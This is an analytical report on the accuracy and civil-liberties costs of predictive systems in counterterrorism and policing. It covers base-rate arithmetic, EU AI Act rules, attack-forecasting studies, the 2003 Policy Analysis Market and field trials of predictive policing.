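Lawson's argument also applies to software that writes attack scenarios. Even if no attacker ever sees the output, it could divert the attention of an agency's analysts from the guns and bombs used in most attacks.

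## The case that the systems predict poorly and harm the people they watch

Civil-liberties groups and some statisticians think the agencies that own these systems pose a greater danger than attackers who might exploit them. Software that tries to pick out future terrorists will mostly pick out innocent people, whom the state may then stop, search or watch. Stanford CIS (2006), a university center that studies law and the Internet, argued that there was "no trade off" between privacy and security, because people lost privacy without becoming any safer.

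### Too few attacks to learn from

After September 11, American agencies took an interest in "data mining", which means searching large collections of records for patterns and using them to predict what people will do. Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the idea in a much-discussed paper, *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They objected to software that searches everybody's records for people who fit a pattern, but not to software that starts from a known suspect and traces that person's contacts.

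Jonas and Harper thought the hijackings supported this distinction. By late August 2001 the FBI was looking for two of the hijackers. The two had used their real names on driver's licenses and bank accounts, and had shared homes, addresses or a credit card with others in the plot. Jonas and Harper argue that a private investigator could have found them with an ordinary search of public records, though they admit that this is easy to say afterward.

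Businesses can predict behavior because they have examples to learn from. Banks train fraud models on many thousands of known cases a year, whereas the United States saw only one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned differently. Even in marketing, where data are plentiful, more than 90 percent of the people a company selects as likely customers don't respond. Mailing one of them a letter wastes about a dollar, but a mistaken terrorism investigation costs the government far more and can also harm the person investigated.

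The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reached a similar but more qualified conclusion. Its committee noted that a bank can usually find out whether a suspicious payment was fraud and correct its model, while an agency rarely learns for certain who is a terrorist. The committee called automated terrorist identification "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". But it did see value in searching for patterns known from earlier plots, partly because this could push terrorists toward methods they had never tried.

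One of the committee's complaints was that most data on terrorists took the form of free text, audio and video, which the software of 2008 handled badly. Language models now handle these formats well, and they can also judge a case from general knowledge, without training on past attacks. However, an agency still needs many known cases to measure how often a model is wrong, and there are very few for terrorism.

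### The base-rate calculation

The base rate is how common the thing being predicted is in the population examined. When it is very low, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose 3,000 people in a population of 300 million are would-be attackers, and a test correctly classifies 99 percent of them and 99 percent of everyone else. It would flag 2,970 of the attackers and about 3 million other people.

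share of flags that are correct = 2,970 ÷ (2,970 + 2,999,970) ≈ 1 in 1,000

If each flag took one investigator a working day, checking the whole list would take more than 13,000 investigators a year. The test would have to clear about 99.999 percent of innocent people for half of its flags to be correct.

A second test helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. The table shows the results if each new test is also 99 percent accurate and the agency keeps only the people whom every test has flagged.

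| Tests applied | Attackers still flagged | Other people still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,970 | about 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 2,940 | about 30,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Three | 2,911 | about 300 | 9 in 10 |

Tests that draw on the same records are rarely independent. If a database merges the files of two people with similar names, every test that uses the merged file may be wrong about the same person. The National Research Council warned that such false matches could be uncomfortably frequent even when agencies link high-quality lists. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 1.5 million innocent people would remain on the list, and only about one flag in 500 would be correct.

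The calculation is somewhat less damning because an agency can lower the 1 percent error rate by raising the cutoff, which would flag far fewer people but miss more attackers. A test that caught only a tenth of the attackers but wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about 3,300 names, 300 of them correct. Such a test might well be worth having, if anyone could build it and show that it worked.

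Jonas and Harper's main example can be read this way too. Shortly after September 11, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched its records for people with traits that might suggest terrorist ties, including ethnicity and religion. His final list of 1,200 people included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper call this a false positive rate of over 99 percent. But the FBI could have looked into 1,200 people, and a random list of that length would almost certainly have contained no hijackers. Their better objection is that Asher made the list when the attackers and their methods were already known. Nothing in the episode suggests that anyone could have produced it before the attacks. The other 1,195 people would also have come under suspicion partly because of their religion.

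### What a wrong flag costs

Harper (2007) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that high false-positive rates would expose law-abiding Americans to investigation for "entirely lawful and innocent behavior". Recent accounts of American traffic stops suggest how this can happen. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a Border Patrol program that the Associated Press uncovered. In the program, AI scans license-plate records and flags some cars as "suspicious" because of where they have been driven, so that officers can pull them over. Laperruque also cites an American Civil Liberties Union account of a woman on a road trip through several states. An officer who claimed to be from the FBI stopped her and said her driving pattern had been flagged.

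Border Patrol units also analyze Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police, who pull over people "not suspected of any specific crime", according to a 404 Media investigation quoted on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026. These are traffic stops, not terrorism investigations, but the legal problem is the same. Jonas and Harper point to *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 case in which the Supreme Court approved a brief stop and pat-down of men after an officer watched them repeatedly pass a shop window. The men's behavior fit the planning of a robbery and no common innocent activity, while a long drive fits many innocent activities.

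In Britain the objection is mainly about discrimination. Amnesty International UK's 2025 report *Automated Racism* found that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used crime-prediction technology, and argued that its use broke Britain's human rights obligations. Police records reflect where officers have patrolled as well as where people have offended, so a model trained on them can repeat old patterns of policing. By June 2026 Amnesty International was calling for a ban on AI systems that profile people by risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

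Most of this evidence comes from ordinary policing. It shows how agencies treat the people they flag, but not how many flags would be wrong in a search for terrorists, where the base rate is far lower. Secrecy makes that error rate hard to determine. When senators asked whether data mining had stopped any attacks, Harper replied that outsiders could hardly tell which programs used it, let alone whether it worked. The same secrecy might hide a successful program as well as a useless one.

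### When human review answers the objection

Agencies reply that a score doesn't determine guilt and only helps staff choose which leads to check first. K. A. Taipale, who had written a law review article on data mining and security, testified at the same Senate hearing as Harper. Taipale (2007) argued more broadly that counterterrorism needed predictive tools, and that technical controls such as tamper-proof audit records could keep them under familiar kinds of oversight. The National Research Council also accepted that pattern searches could help people decide where to spend scarce investigative time, but insisted that no agency should arrest or search anyone, or deny anyone's rights, solely because of a data-mining result.

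The reply works well for tips from the public, because somebody has already noticed something and the base rate is much higher. Suppose five of a day's 5,000 tips concern a real plot. The same 99 percent test would put about 55 tips at the top of the pile, and on average one in 11 of them would be real. Staff can read those in a morning. If they read all the others later, as the FBI says its staff do with calls and electronic tips, a wrong score causes a delay but doesn't put anyone under suspicion.

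Human review can also serve as the second test in the calculation if the reviewer brings in new evidence. An investigator who calls the person who sent a tip, or checks whether a suspect was in the country, is more likely to catch the software's mistake than one who only reads the same merged file with a high score next to it.

The reply is much weaker for the flagged drivers. The human check is the traffic stop, and by the time an officer realizes that the software was wrong, the stop has already harmed the driver. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a campaign by the British civil-liberties group Liberty, calls for a named person to be accountable for every AI-assisted decision and for anyone affected to have the right to challenge it. Those demands would give "human review" some concrete requirements, but they wouldn't make the flags more accurate.

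An agency also has to show that its staff do better with the scores than without them, which is feasible for some kinds of prediction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts that the Dutch probation service used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year until an investigation found that it misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the service to fix the tool or stop using it. Reoffending is common enough for investigators to compare predictions with what happened, but mass-casualty attacks are too rare for anyone to do this with any confidence.

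### What European law bans

The European Union has written part of the civil-liberties case into law. Since February 2, 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. Police software that predicts crime using only people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would probably be illegal, according to a European Commission example repeated by the law firm Wiggin. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the EU left this ban unchanged when it amended the act in July 2026.

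The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines require any other factors to be real, substantial and meaningful, so an agency can't avoid the ban by adding a token one. The guidelines also exclude predictions about places from the ban, as long as they don't profile individuals. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding.

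Police tools that fall outside the ban because they support human judgment in this way count as "high-risk" and are subject to requirements such as human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements until December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then.

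The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A product sold for both police work and national security has to comply. But under the act's preamble, which DATUREX reproduces, a system sold for law enforcement falls outside the act when it is used for national security. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the guidelines don't define the boundary between law enforcement and national security. Counterterrorism often involves both, so an intelligence service may be free to run software that the police are barred from using.

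The ban also has little to do with inversion risk, because it applies only to scoring people. It does not cover a vulnerability map or an attack simulation that assesses no individual.

### A vulnerability map needs no suspects

Predicting who will attack is hard because attackers are rare, hide their intentions and may not have made up their minds. Assessing buildings and power lines doesn't involve these problems. An inspector can visit a site, count the people who use it and see how well it is protected, and an engineer can estimate the effects of losing it without knowing who might attack it. A map of vulnerable sites can still be wrong, for instance if it relies on old inspections, but the rarity of terrorism doesn't make it less accurate.

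An agency could therefore own a scoring tool that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 and a good vulnerability map, perhaps in the same software package. A thief who took both would have little use for the scores but could use the map. Jonas and Harper show that software can't pick out terrorists, but that doesn't mean a leak from a threat-anticipation system would be harmless. They also warn that large collections of data attract both insiders and outsiders, which is a reason to worry about leaks.

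Protecting the public from the state and protecting it from attackers can call for opposite policies. Liberty wants the police to be fully transparent about their use of AI. This is mostly right for tools that score people, since an attacker gains little from a published error rate, but a published ranking of poorly protected sites could help one choose a target. Some safeguards serve both purposes. The National Research Council recommended logging every query by every user, including fully authorized ones. That log could expose both an officer who looks up a neighbor and a contractor who copies a map of vulnerable sites.

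## How well models forecast terrorist attacks

Forecasts of where and when attacks will happen put no individual under suspicion, but the models that produce them also have few past attacks to learn from. Software can estimate fairly well which parts of a violent region will be attacked in the next week. It does much worse where attacks are isolated, and published tests give little reason to think it could predict a particular mass-casualty attack.

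### Building a forecast

In *Predicting non-state terrorism worldwide* (2021), Python, Bender and colleagues tried to forecast attacks across most of the inhabited world using only public data.

1. Divide the map into cells and the calendar into weeks. Each cell measured half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, or about 55 kilometers on a side at the equator. With 26,551 cells and 795 weeks between 2002 and 2016, the researchers had about 21 million "cell-weeks."
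2. Label each cell-week 1 if the Global Terrorism Database records at least one attack there that week, and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Add features that might help predict the label. Twenty of them change slowly or not at all, such as population density, roads, distance to the capital and the night lights that satellites pick up. Another 14 describe earlier attacks in the cell, nearby and in the country.
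4. Train a model to estimate the probability of a 1 from these features. The researchers trained separate models for 13 regions. Their best methods combined the results of many decision trees.
5. Test the model on later periods. The researchers trained on several years and then predicted the following year week by week, comparing models on data from 2012 to 2016.

The last step matters because an agency making a real forecast has only earlier data. The model forecasts terrorist attacks without distinguishing them by size, because a cell-week with one failed bomb gets the same label as one with a massacre.

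### Why accuracy misleads

About 99.8 percent of the cell-weeks had no attack. A program that always predicted "no attack" would therefore be 99.8 percent accurate, and it would never warn anyone. Two other measures are more informative:

precision = correct warnings ÷ all warnings

recall = attacks that the model warned of ÷ all attacks

Suppose 20 of 10,000 cell-weeks have an attack and a model issues 50 warnings, with these results:

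| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 15 | 35 |
| No warning | 5 | 9,945 |

The model is right in 15 of its 50 warnings, a precision of 30 percent, and it predicts 15 of the 20 attacks, a recall of 75 percent. Its accuracy is 99.6 percent, slightly lower than that of the program that never warns, but police would prefer the model because the program misses every attack.

Lowering the cutoff for a warning raises recall but usually reduces precision, as it does when flagging people. Researchers therefore use measures that cover every possible cutoff, most commonly the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen cell-week with an attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because attacks are rare, AUROC can be high even when nearly all warnings are false, just as an accurate test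 for future terrorists would mostly flag innocent people.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) deals with this better. It is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing gives a score equal to the share of cell-weeks with an attack, which is close to zero for terrorism.

### Frequent attacks and isolated ones

Python and colleagues' best models had average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.97 across the 13 regions, which looks excellent. Their AUPRC results varied much more. In the Middle East and North Africa, South Asia, and Southeast Asia, where attacks were most common, the tree-based models had AUPRCs between 17 and 51 percent. Very roughly, between one in six and one in two of their warnings were right. That accuracy could well help an agency decide where to send a limited number of patrols.

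The scores were between 0.2 and 2 percent in North America, Central America and the Caribbean, Central Asia, East Asia, and Australasia and Oceania. Central Asia had attacks in 0.022 percent of cell-weeks. The best model there scored about 63 times as high as guessing. This shows that it had detected a real pattern, but almost all of its warnings would still have been false.

The most useful feature overall was the time since the last attack in the same grid cell. Population density, travel time to a large city, roads, night lights and local economic output also ranked high. The models therefore largely extended existing patterns of violence, which works well for an active insurgency but poorly for an isolated plot.

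*Predicting terrorist attacks in the United States using localized news data* (Krieg, Smith and colleagues, 2022) argues that even good scores can mislead, because a model tested on data pooled across locations can score well by identifying which places are generally dangerous. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts an attack every day in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington, and never anywhere else. The paper puts this model's AUROC at 0.733, although the model would be useless for deciding when to act. Based on the paper's count of attacks, its warnings would come true on about one day in 73.

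They also objected that most of the inputs, apart from the record of recent attacks, hardly change from week to week, so the models had little information to use in places with no such record. This criticism is largely fair, because an input like road density can help identify a dangerous district but can't help predict which week will be dangerous. Still, the other inputs added something, since Python and colleagues showed that in most regions their models beat simpler ones that used only past attacks.

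Krieg and colleagues tried to predict the day of an attack from the news. They used 862 daily measures of the topics, events and tone in coverage of each American state, and trained and tested their models separately for each state. Their data covered 1,413 days from February 2015 to the end of 2018 and included 229 attacks, fewer than a fifth of which killed anyone. The best model had an AUROC between 0.667 and 0.685 in New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. In California, which had as many attacks as New York, it did slightly worse than guessing. In the eight states with five to seven attacks each, the models did no better than chance.

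Even these modest results may be too favorable. The researchers tried many combinations of method and time window before choosing the best. They also split the days into five blocks and tested on each after training on the other four, so four of the five tests used some training data from after the period being predicted. AUROC, their main measure, doesn't show how many false alarms police would face for each real attack.

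### What newer models add

Some recent work reports better scores without improving on these forecasts. Abewardhana, Lakmali and Genovese (2026), in *Spatial intensity modelling of ISIS-related attacks using random forest regression*, modeled about 8,000 attacks by the Islamic State from 2012 to 2019. Their model explained 84 percent of the variation in attack intensity between places. They trained it on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest, but every attack in the same map cell had the same target value, calculated from the whole period. A model can therefore score well by matching test attacks to locations in its training data. The researchers describe the method as a way to study past patterns and say it is unsuitable for real-time prediction.

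Language models are a bigger change because their general knowledge makes them less dependent on data about past attacks. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) makes a comparison that could show how much recent information adds to that knowledge. In one condition, models forecast armed conflict using only what they learned in training. In the other, they also receive conflict indicators and a summary of the previous three months' news, and forecast the following month.

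By mid-2025, language models were already fairly good forecasters on general questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on two quarters of questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Lu concluded that the leading models could be as good as the average human on such a site, whereas a year earlier models had struggled to approach a human crowd's accuracy. Models have improved greatly since, so this result is best treated as a minimum. Lu also found that models did worse when the prompt used a narrative, even with the same news articles, which is a reason not to treat an AI-written attack scenario as a prediction.

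It is hard to say how far this skill extends to rare attacks. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. If attacks occur in 0.2 percent of cell-weeks, someone who always answers "0.2 percent" scores about 0.002 without distinguishing one place from another. Python and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring improvement over a constant forecast, and most of their models did poorly on that measure in the quietest regions.

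Old attacks are a poor test of a language model because its training data may include reports of them. A fair test needs attacks that happened after the training data ended. Active conflicts provide many such attacks, but in a peaceful country they are so rare that the model would probably be obsolete before enough had happened to test it.

### The chance of another September 11

Statisticians can say something about very large attacks if they give up on predicting where and when. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They set aside the attack on New York and fitted curves to the death tolls of the larger attacks, mostly those that killed at least ten people. One curve that fitted well was a power law:

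P(at least x deaths) ∝ x^(−1.4)

On this curve, an attack with ten times as many deaths is about 25 times rarer. That is a slow decline, so very large attacks are rare but not freakish. The curve implied that any one deadly attack had a probability q of about 0.000027 of killing at least as many people as the attack on New York. For n attacks:

P(at least one that large) = 1 − (1 − q)^n = 1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 0.30

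Other curves fitted the data about as well and gave lower estimates. Allowing for uncertainty about where the power law begins gave a higher one. The estimates ranged from 11 to 35 percent.

Clauset and Woodard then forecast the chance of at least one attack on that scale from 2012 to 2021. It was 19 to 46 percent if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year worldwide, 4 to 12 percent if there were 400, and 64 to 94 percent if there were 10,000. The outcome of a single decade could hardly show whether such a forecast was right.

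A 30 percent chance over 40 years is a little under 1 percent a year for the whole world. Spread evenly over the cells that Python and colleagues used, it comes to roughly one in 150 million for a given cell in a given week. The actual risk is uneven, but the calculation uses only the number and sizes of attacks, so it can't show which places or weeks are more dangerous. It could help an insurer or a government deciding how much to spend on preparedness, but neither a police chief nor an attacker could use it to choose a location.

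The estimate also assumes that the size of each attack is an independent draw from a fixed probability distribution. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), in the journal that published the estimate, reports that commentators questioned this assumption. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), one of the published comments, also expresses doubt that the estimate's time scales were useful. Clauset and Woodard agreed that the assumption would fail over very long periods, but thought the data supported it globally over the decades they studied.

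### What an attacker could learn from a forecast

Someone planning an attack would learn little from these forecasts. They depend heavily on where attacks have already happened, which people in a violent area know and others can look up. They are also coarse, since a cell of about 3,000 square kilometers can contain a whole city. Where attacks are rare, most of the warnings are false, so the map is not much use to anyone.

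A published forecast could reveal where defenders will be. If police always send extra patrols to the ten districts with the highest scores, anyone who sees the list knows where those patrols will go, and the eleventh district becomes a more attractive target. Python and colleagues warn that groups could respond to targeted protection by moving their attacks to more vulnerable areas. They add that if the forecast has identified the places where attacks achieve the most for the resources used, guarding those places at least forces groups to use more resources.

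Knowing the rule that links scores to patrols is mainly what helps an attacker plan here. An agency could publish its forecasts and keep that rule secret, or not follow a fixed rule. The list also leaves out how well each district was already protected, so an attacker who assumed that a low score meant few guards could be badly wrong.

### When acting on a forecast makes it wrong

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 districts a 40 percent chance of an attack next week. If police do nothing, about 40 of the districts will have one. If extra patrols halve the risk, only about 20 will, and the model will seem to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. A model that wrongly predicted 40 percent when the true risk was 20 percent could produce the same record if the patrols had no effect.

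Retraining the model on the new data can lead the agency to withdraw patrols that are still needed, because the patrolled districts now look safer than they would be without them. If some attackers moved elsewhere, the original forecast will also have been too low for the districts they moved to.

Clauset and Woodard point out that their database includes only attacks that occurred, so their probabilities depend on the prevention efforts of the time. Their estimate of 11 to 35 percent is the risk that remained after police and intelligence agencies had stopped the attacks they could, and it would not hold if those efforts changed greatly.

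An agency could test whether the patrols or the model deserved the credit by randomly selecting some high-risk districts to receive no extra protection. Few officials would agree to this for terrorism, and it would be hard to defend to the victims of an attack there.

### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 the Pentagon nearly opened a prediction market to the public, and senators objected that terrorists could exploit it. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar trades at 20 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of the event at about 20 percent.

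The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the Policy Analysis Market. Robin Hanson, a George Mason University professor who worked on it, describes the plans in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would have forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries, quarter by quarter. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. A hundred testers were to start on September 1, 2003, with $100 each, and public trading was to follow in January.

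On July 28, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project at a press conference, where Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" (*Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, 2003). The project's website had said that DARPA would not know traders' identities. Wyden asked what would stop terrorists from betting on their own attacks to raise money, or placing false bets to mislead the authorities. The next day, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz told a Senate committee that the Pentagon would end the market, which he said he had first learned of from that morning's newspaper (The Washington Times, 2003).

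The developers were partly to blame for the senators' misunderstanding. Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people would bet on individual attacks, and complains that nobody in Congress checked with the team before the cancellation. But the team's website showed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as sample contracts. On the site, the developers also invited traders to propose further topics and suggested that these might include terrorist attacks, according to Science News. By Hanson's own account, the planned topics included Western casualties from terrorism, and DARPA had described the wider program to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel.

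The fear that terrorists would profit from the market was weak because the possible winnings were small. Hanson says the budget limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. Someone who spent $30 on contracts at five cents each would have received $600 if the event happened, or somewhat less if buying pushed up the price. Anonymous traders might have opened many accounts, but a group capable of a major attack would hardly have needed the money. Charles Polk, who ran the company developing the market, told MSNBC (2003) that terrorists betting on their own attack would have provided the kind of warning the market was meant to detect.

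Polk's answer doesn't address false bets. An attacker could have spent a few tens of dollars trying to raise the price of instability in one country to draw attention from another. Small bets would have had limited effect, though, and other traders could have made money by correcting the price. The developers ran laboratory experiments on manipulation from the start. Manipulation differs from inversion risk because the attacker would be corrupting the defender's forecast instead of learning from it.

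The Pentagon cancelled the market before the first testers could use it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. In an early trial, a dozen students trading for real money over a few days made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then switched to a design in which an automated trader always offered a price, and this did better in the laboratory.

A market in specific attacks would also have faced the problem that its forecasts could prevent the attacks they predicted. Crooked Timber's *Roll the bones* (2003) pointed out that if a rising price helped officials stop an attack, the people who had correctly bet on it would lose their money. Traders who foresaw this would have less reason to bet, and the price might never rise high enough to alert anyone. A contract could return everyone's money if the government intervened and pay out only if it didn't.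 But traders would then have to know whether the government had intervened, which in counterterrorism is often secret.

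## What trials of predictive policing found

Predictive policing uses statistics to estimate where crimes will happen, or who will be involved in them, so that police can step in first. Police forces have been able to test it in the field because a large city has enough burglaries and car thefts in a few months for researchers to compare days or districts with and without a forecast. Mass-casualty attacks are far too rare for counterterrorism agencies to run similar tests, so trials of predictive policing offer some of the best evidence on how a threat-anticipation system might work in practice.

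For predictive policing to prevent crime, the model has to identify places or people at higher risk, police have to act on the forecast, and their action has to work. If crime doesn't fall in a trial, any of these steps may have failed.

### The studies and who ran them

The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, tried out its own forecasting model in 2012, and RAND, a research organization, published an evaluation in 2014. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared an algorithm with police crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested three ways of policing the areas that a commercial program had picked. The Markup's news article *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared forecasts for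 Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes later reported there. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) studied a Chicago police list of the people thought most likely to be involved in gun violence.

| Place and period | Forecast | Comparison | Source of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport, June to December 2012 | Property crime in 400-foot squares over the next month | Three districts with forecast maps, three with maps of recent crimes | The police department |
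| Los Angeles, November 2011 to January 2013 | Burglary, car theft and theft from cars in 150-meter squares, usually for a 12-hour shift | Days with the algorithm's map, days with an analyst's map | The researchers' algorithm |
| Philadelphia, June 2015 to January 2016 | Property crime, then violent crime, in 500-foot squares for an eight-hour shift | Five districts each with usual policing, officers told of the forecast, a marked car or an unmarked car | HunchLab, a commercial program |
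| Plainfield, February to December 2018 | One type of crime at a given location | Forecasts against reported crimes, only where police had not gone | Geolitica, a commercial program |
| Chicago, from March 2013 | People at high risk of homicide | 426 people on the list, similar people who were not on it | Illinois Institute of Technology |

In the first three studies, researchers chose districts or days at random. The Chicago police would not allow this, so RAND's researchers used statistical matching to find a comparison group.

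Five of the seven Los Angeles researchers had a stake in the product. Two had co-founded PredPol, which sold forecasts to police, and three sat on its board of advisors. The other two worked for the police forces in the trial. The paper discloses the company ties. Officers and their commanders didn't know who or what had produced their maps. This protected the trial against some kinds of bias, but the researchers could still have chosen an analysis that favored the product. The Plainfield forecasts came from the same company, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

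The Philadelphia researchers had no financial stake in HunchLab, although one of them was the deputy commissioner in charge of patrols. RAND did not build either of the models it evaluated.

### Whether the models predicted crime

The Los Angeles algorithm came from the study of earthquakes, where similar models describe aftershocks. It estimated the rate of crime in each square at time t as:

rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

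Here μ is the square's usual crime rate, estimated from the past year. Each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, adds risk that fades at a rate set by ω. On average, each crime sets off θ further crimes. The computer ranked every square and put the top 20 on a map for the next shift.

Mohler and colleagues measured a forecast's accuracy without the effect of patrols by counting the crimes in its chosen squares when officers weren't using it.

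| Area | Algorithm | Analyst | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |

These percentages measure recall, the share of all crimes that the forecast predicted. The algorithm beat the analysts everywhere but missed more than nine crimes in ten. Its precision, the share of chosen squares where a crime happened, was even lower. In Los Angeles it chose 40 squares a day for 117 days, or about 4,700 in all, and only 46 crimes happened in them, so at least 99% of the chosen squares had no crime.

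The Plainfield result looks much worse, partly because it measures precision, the share of forecasts that proved correct. The reporters, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu, examined 23,631 forecasts and found that fewer than 100, or under 0.5 percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Officers sent to these locations would almost never have encountered the predicted crime. But the Los Angeles algorithm would have scored only about 1 percent on a similar measure, despite catching nearly five times as many crimes as choosing locations at random. To tell whether the Plainfield forecasts beat chance, one would also need to know how often crimes happened in places the software didn't pick.

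In Philadelphia, the predicted squares and those next to them covered about 7 percent of the control districts and contained 14 percent of their property crimes. Ratcliffe and colleagues had made accurate prediction harder by setting the software to select three squares in every district, even those with little crime. They also added slight random variation to the selections, because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same places was boring.

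Trials of predictive policing suggest a limit on how much a forecast can tell police. In Los Angeles, 62 percent of the squares the algorithm chose were still on the map 30 days later, compared with only 3 percent of those chosen by analysts, who focused on recent crimes. Much of the algorithm's advantage may therefore have come from repeatedly choosing places that are dangerous all year. In Shreveport, RAND's researchers saw officers look at new maps and say they already knew where the hot spots were.

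Predicting individual victims was harder. The first version of the Chicago model gave people higher scores if someone arrested with them, or an associate of that person, had later died by homicide. Three of the 426 people on its list were among the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year, so precision and recall were both about 0.7 percent.

The people on the list were more than 200 times as likely to die by homicide as residents with no criminal record, but the list did not include 402 of the 405 victims. The developers later reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on an improved list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That result is much better, but it covers a longer period and a far more common outcome than homicide, and it is the developers' own figure.

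### Whether police acted on the forecasts

In Shreveport, commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers would do in the predicted squares, but the meetings never happened. One command sent two-officer cars that didn't answer routine calls, while another let its officers respond to calls and concentrate on drugs and truancy. Overtime on the project dropped from 1,149 hours in June to 351 in December as officers fell ill, went on leave or preferred other overtime work.

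Chicago police commanders received a list of names with almost no guidance on what to do about them. RAND researchers observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and more than two-thirds didn't mention the list. Most districts simply told officers to contact the people on it.

Officers in Plainfield visited the predicted locations so rarely that reporters at The Markup at first assumed the data were incomplete, according to *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). The reporters excluded the locations that officers did visit from their analysis, because a patrol there might have prevented the predicted crime.

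Philadelphia did better by giving some districts a car with no other regular duties. Even then, researchers who rode along found that patrols reached at least 50 percent coverage of the predicted areas for less than four hours of an eight-hour shift. Cars broke down, and officers who made an arrest could be gone for the rest of the day.

### Whether crime fell

RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in Shreveport's forecast districts than in the others. Two of the three forecast districts had dedicated cars. In the first four months, when officers put in the most hours, those two had 35 percent less property crime than their comparison districts, but the improvement didn't last. RAND could not say whether the forecasts, the extra effort or the style of policing caused the difference.

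The Los Angeles study reports that patrols using the algorithm cut crime by 7.4 percent. This figure doesn't come from comparing algorithm days with analyst days. Mohler and colleagues related each day's crimes in a police division to the time officers spent in the chosen squares:

crimes that day = the division's usual level + β × minutes of patrol

On algorithm days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime (β ≈ −0.001). At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of about 58. The estimate for analyst days was half as large and not statistically significant.

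The researchers assigned the maps at random, but not the minutes officers spent in the squares. Officers went when they had time, and they probably had less time on days with a lot of crime. That could make β negative even if the patrols achieved nothing. The same problem affects analyst days, so it doesn't easily explain why the algorithm's estimate was larger. But the gap between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

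In the paper's counts, the Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. The published counts for the third division leave out some analyst shifts. The algorithm may have reduced crime by a few percent, since these numbers are too small to rule that out. But the study's evidence that the algorithm predicted more crime than the analysts did is much better than its evidence that the algorithm prevented more.

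In Philadelphia, marked cars produced the most encouraging result, with 31 percent fewer property crimes than expected in the predicted areas, but this was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 73 percent fewer crimes to 78 percent more. The five control districts had only 68 property crimes in their predicted areas in three months, so a 31 percent drop there would be about 21 crimes. Unmarked cars made no clear difference, and neither did telling officers about the forecast.

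The trial also couldn't show how much of any benefit came from the software. No district had a dedicated marked car patrolling areas chosen without the software, and a marked car may deter theft in any area where theft occurs. Ratcliffe and colleagues were mainly testing what police should do in a predicted area, so this is more a limit on what others can conclude from the trial than a flaw in it.

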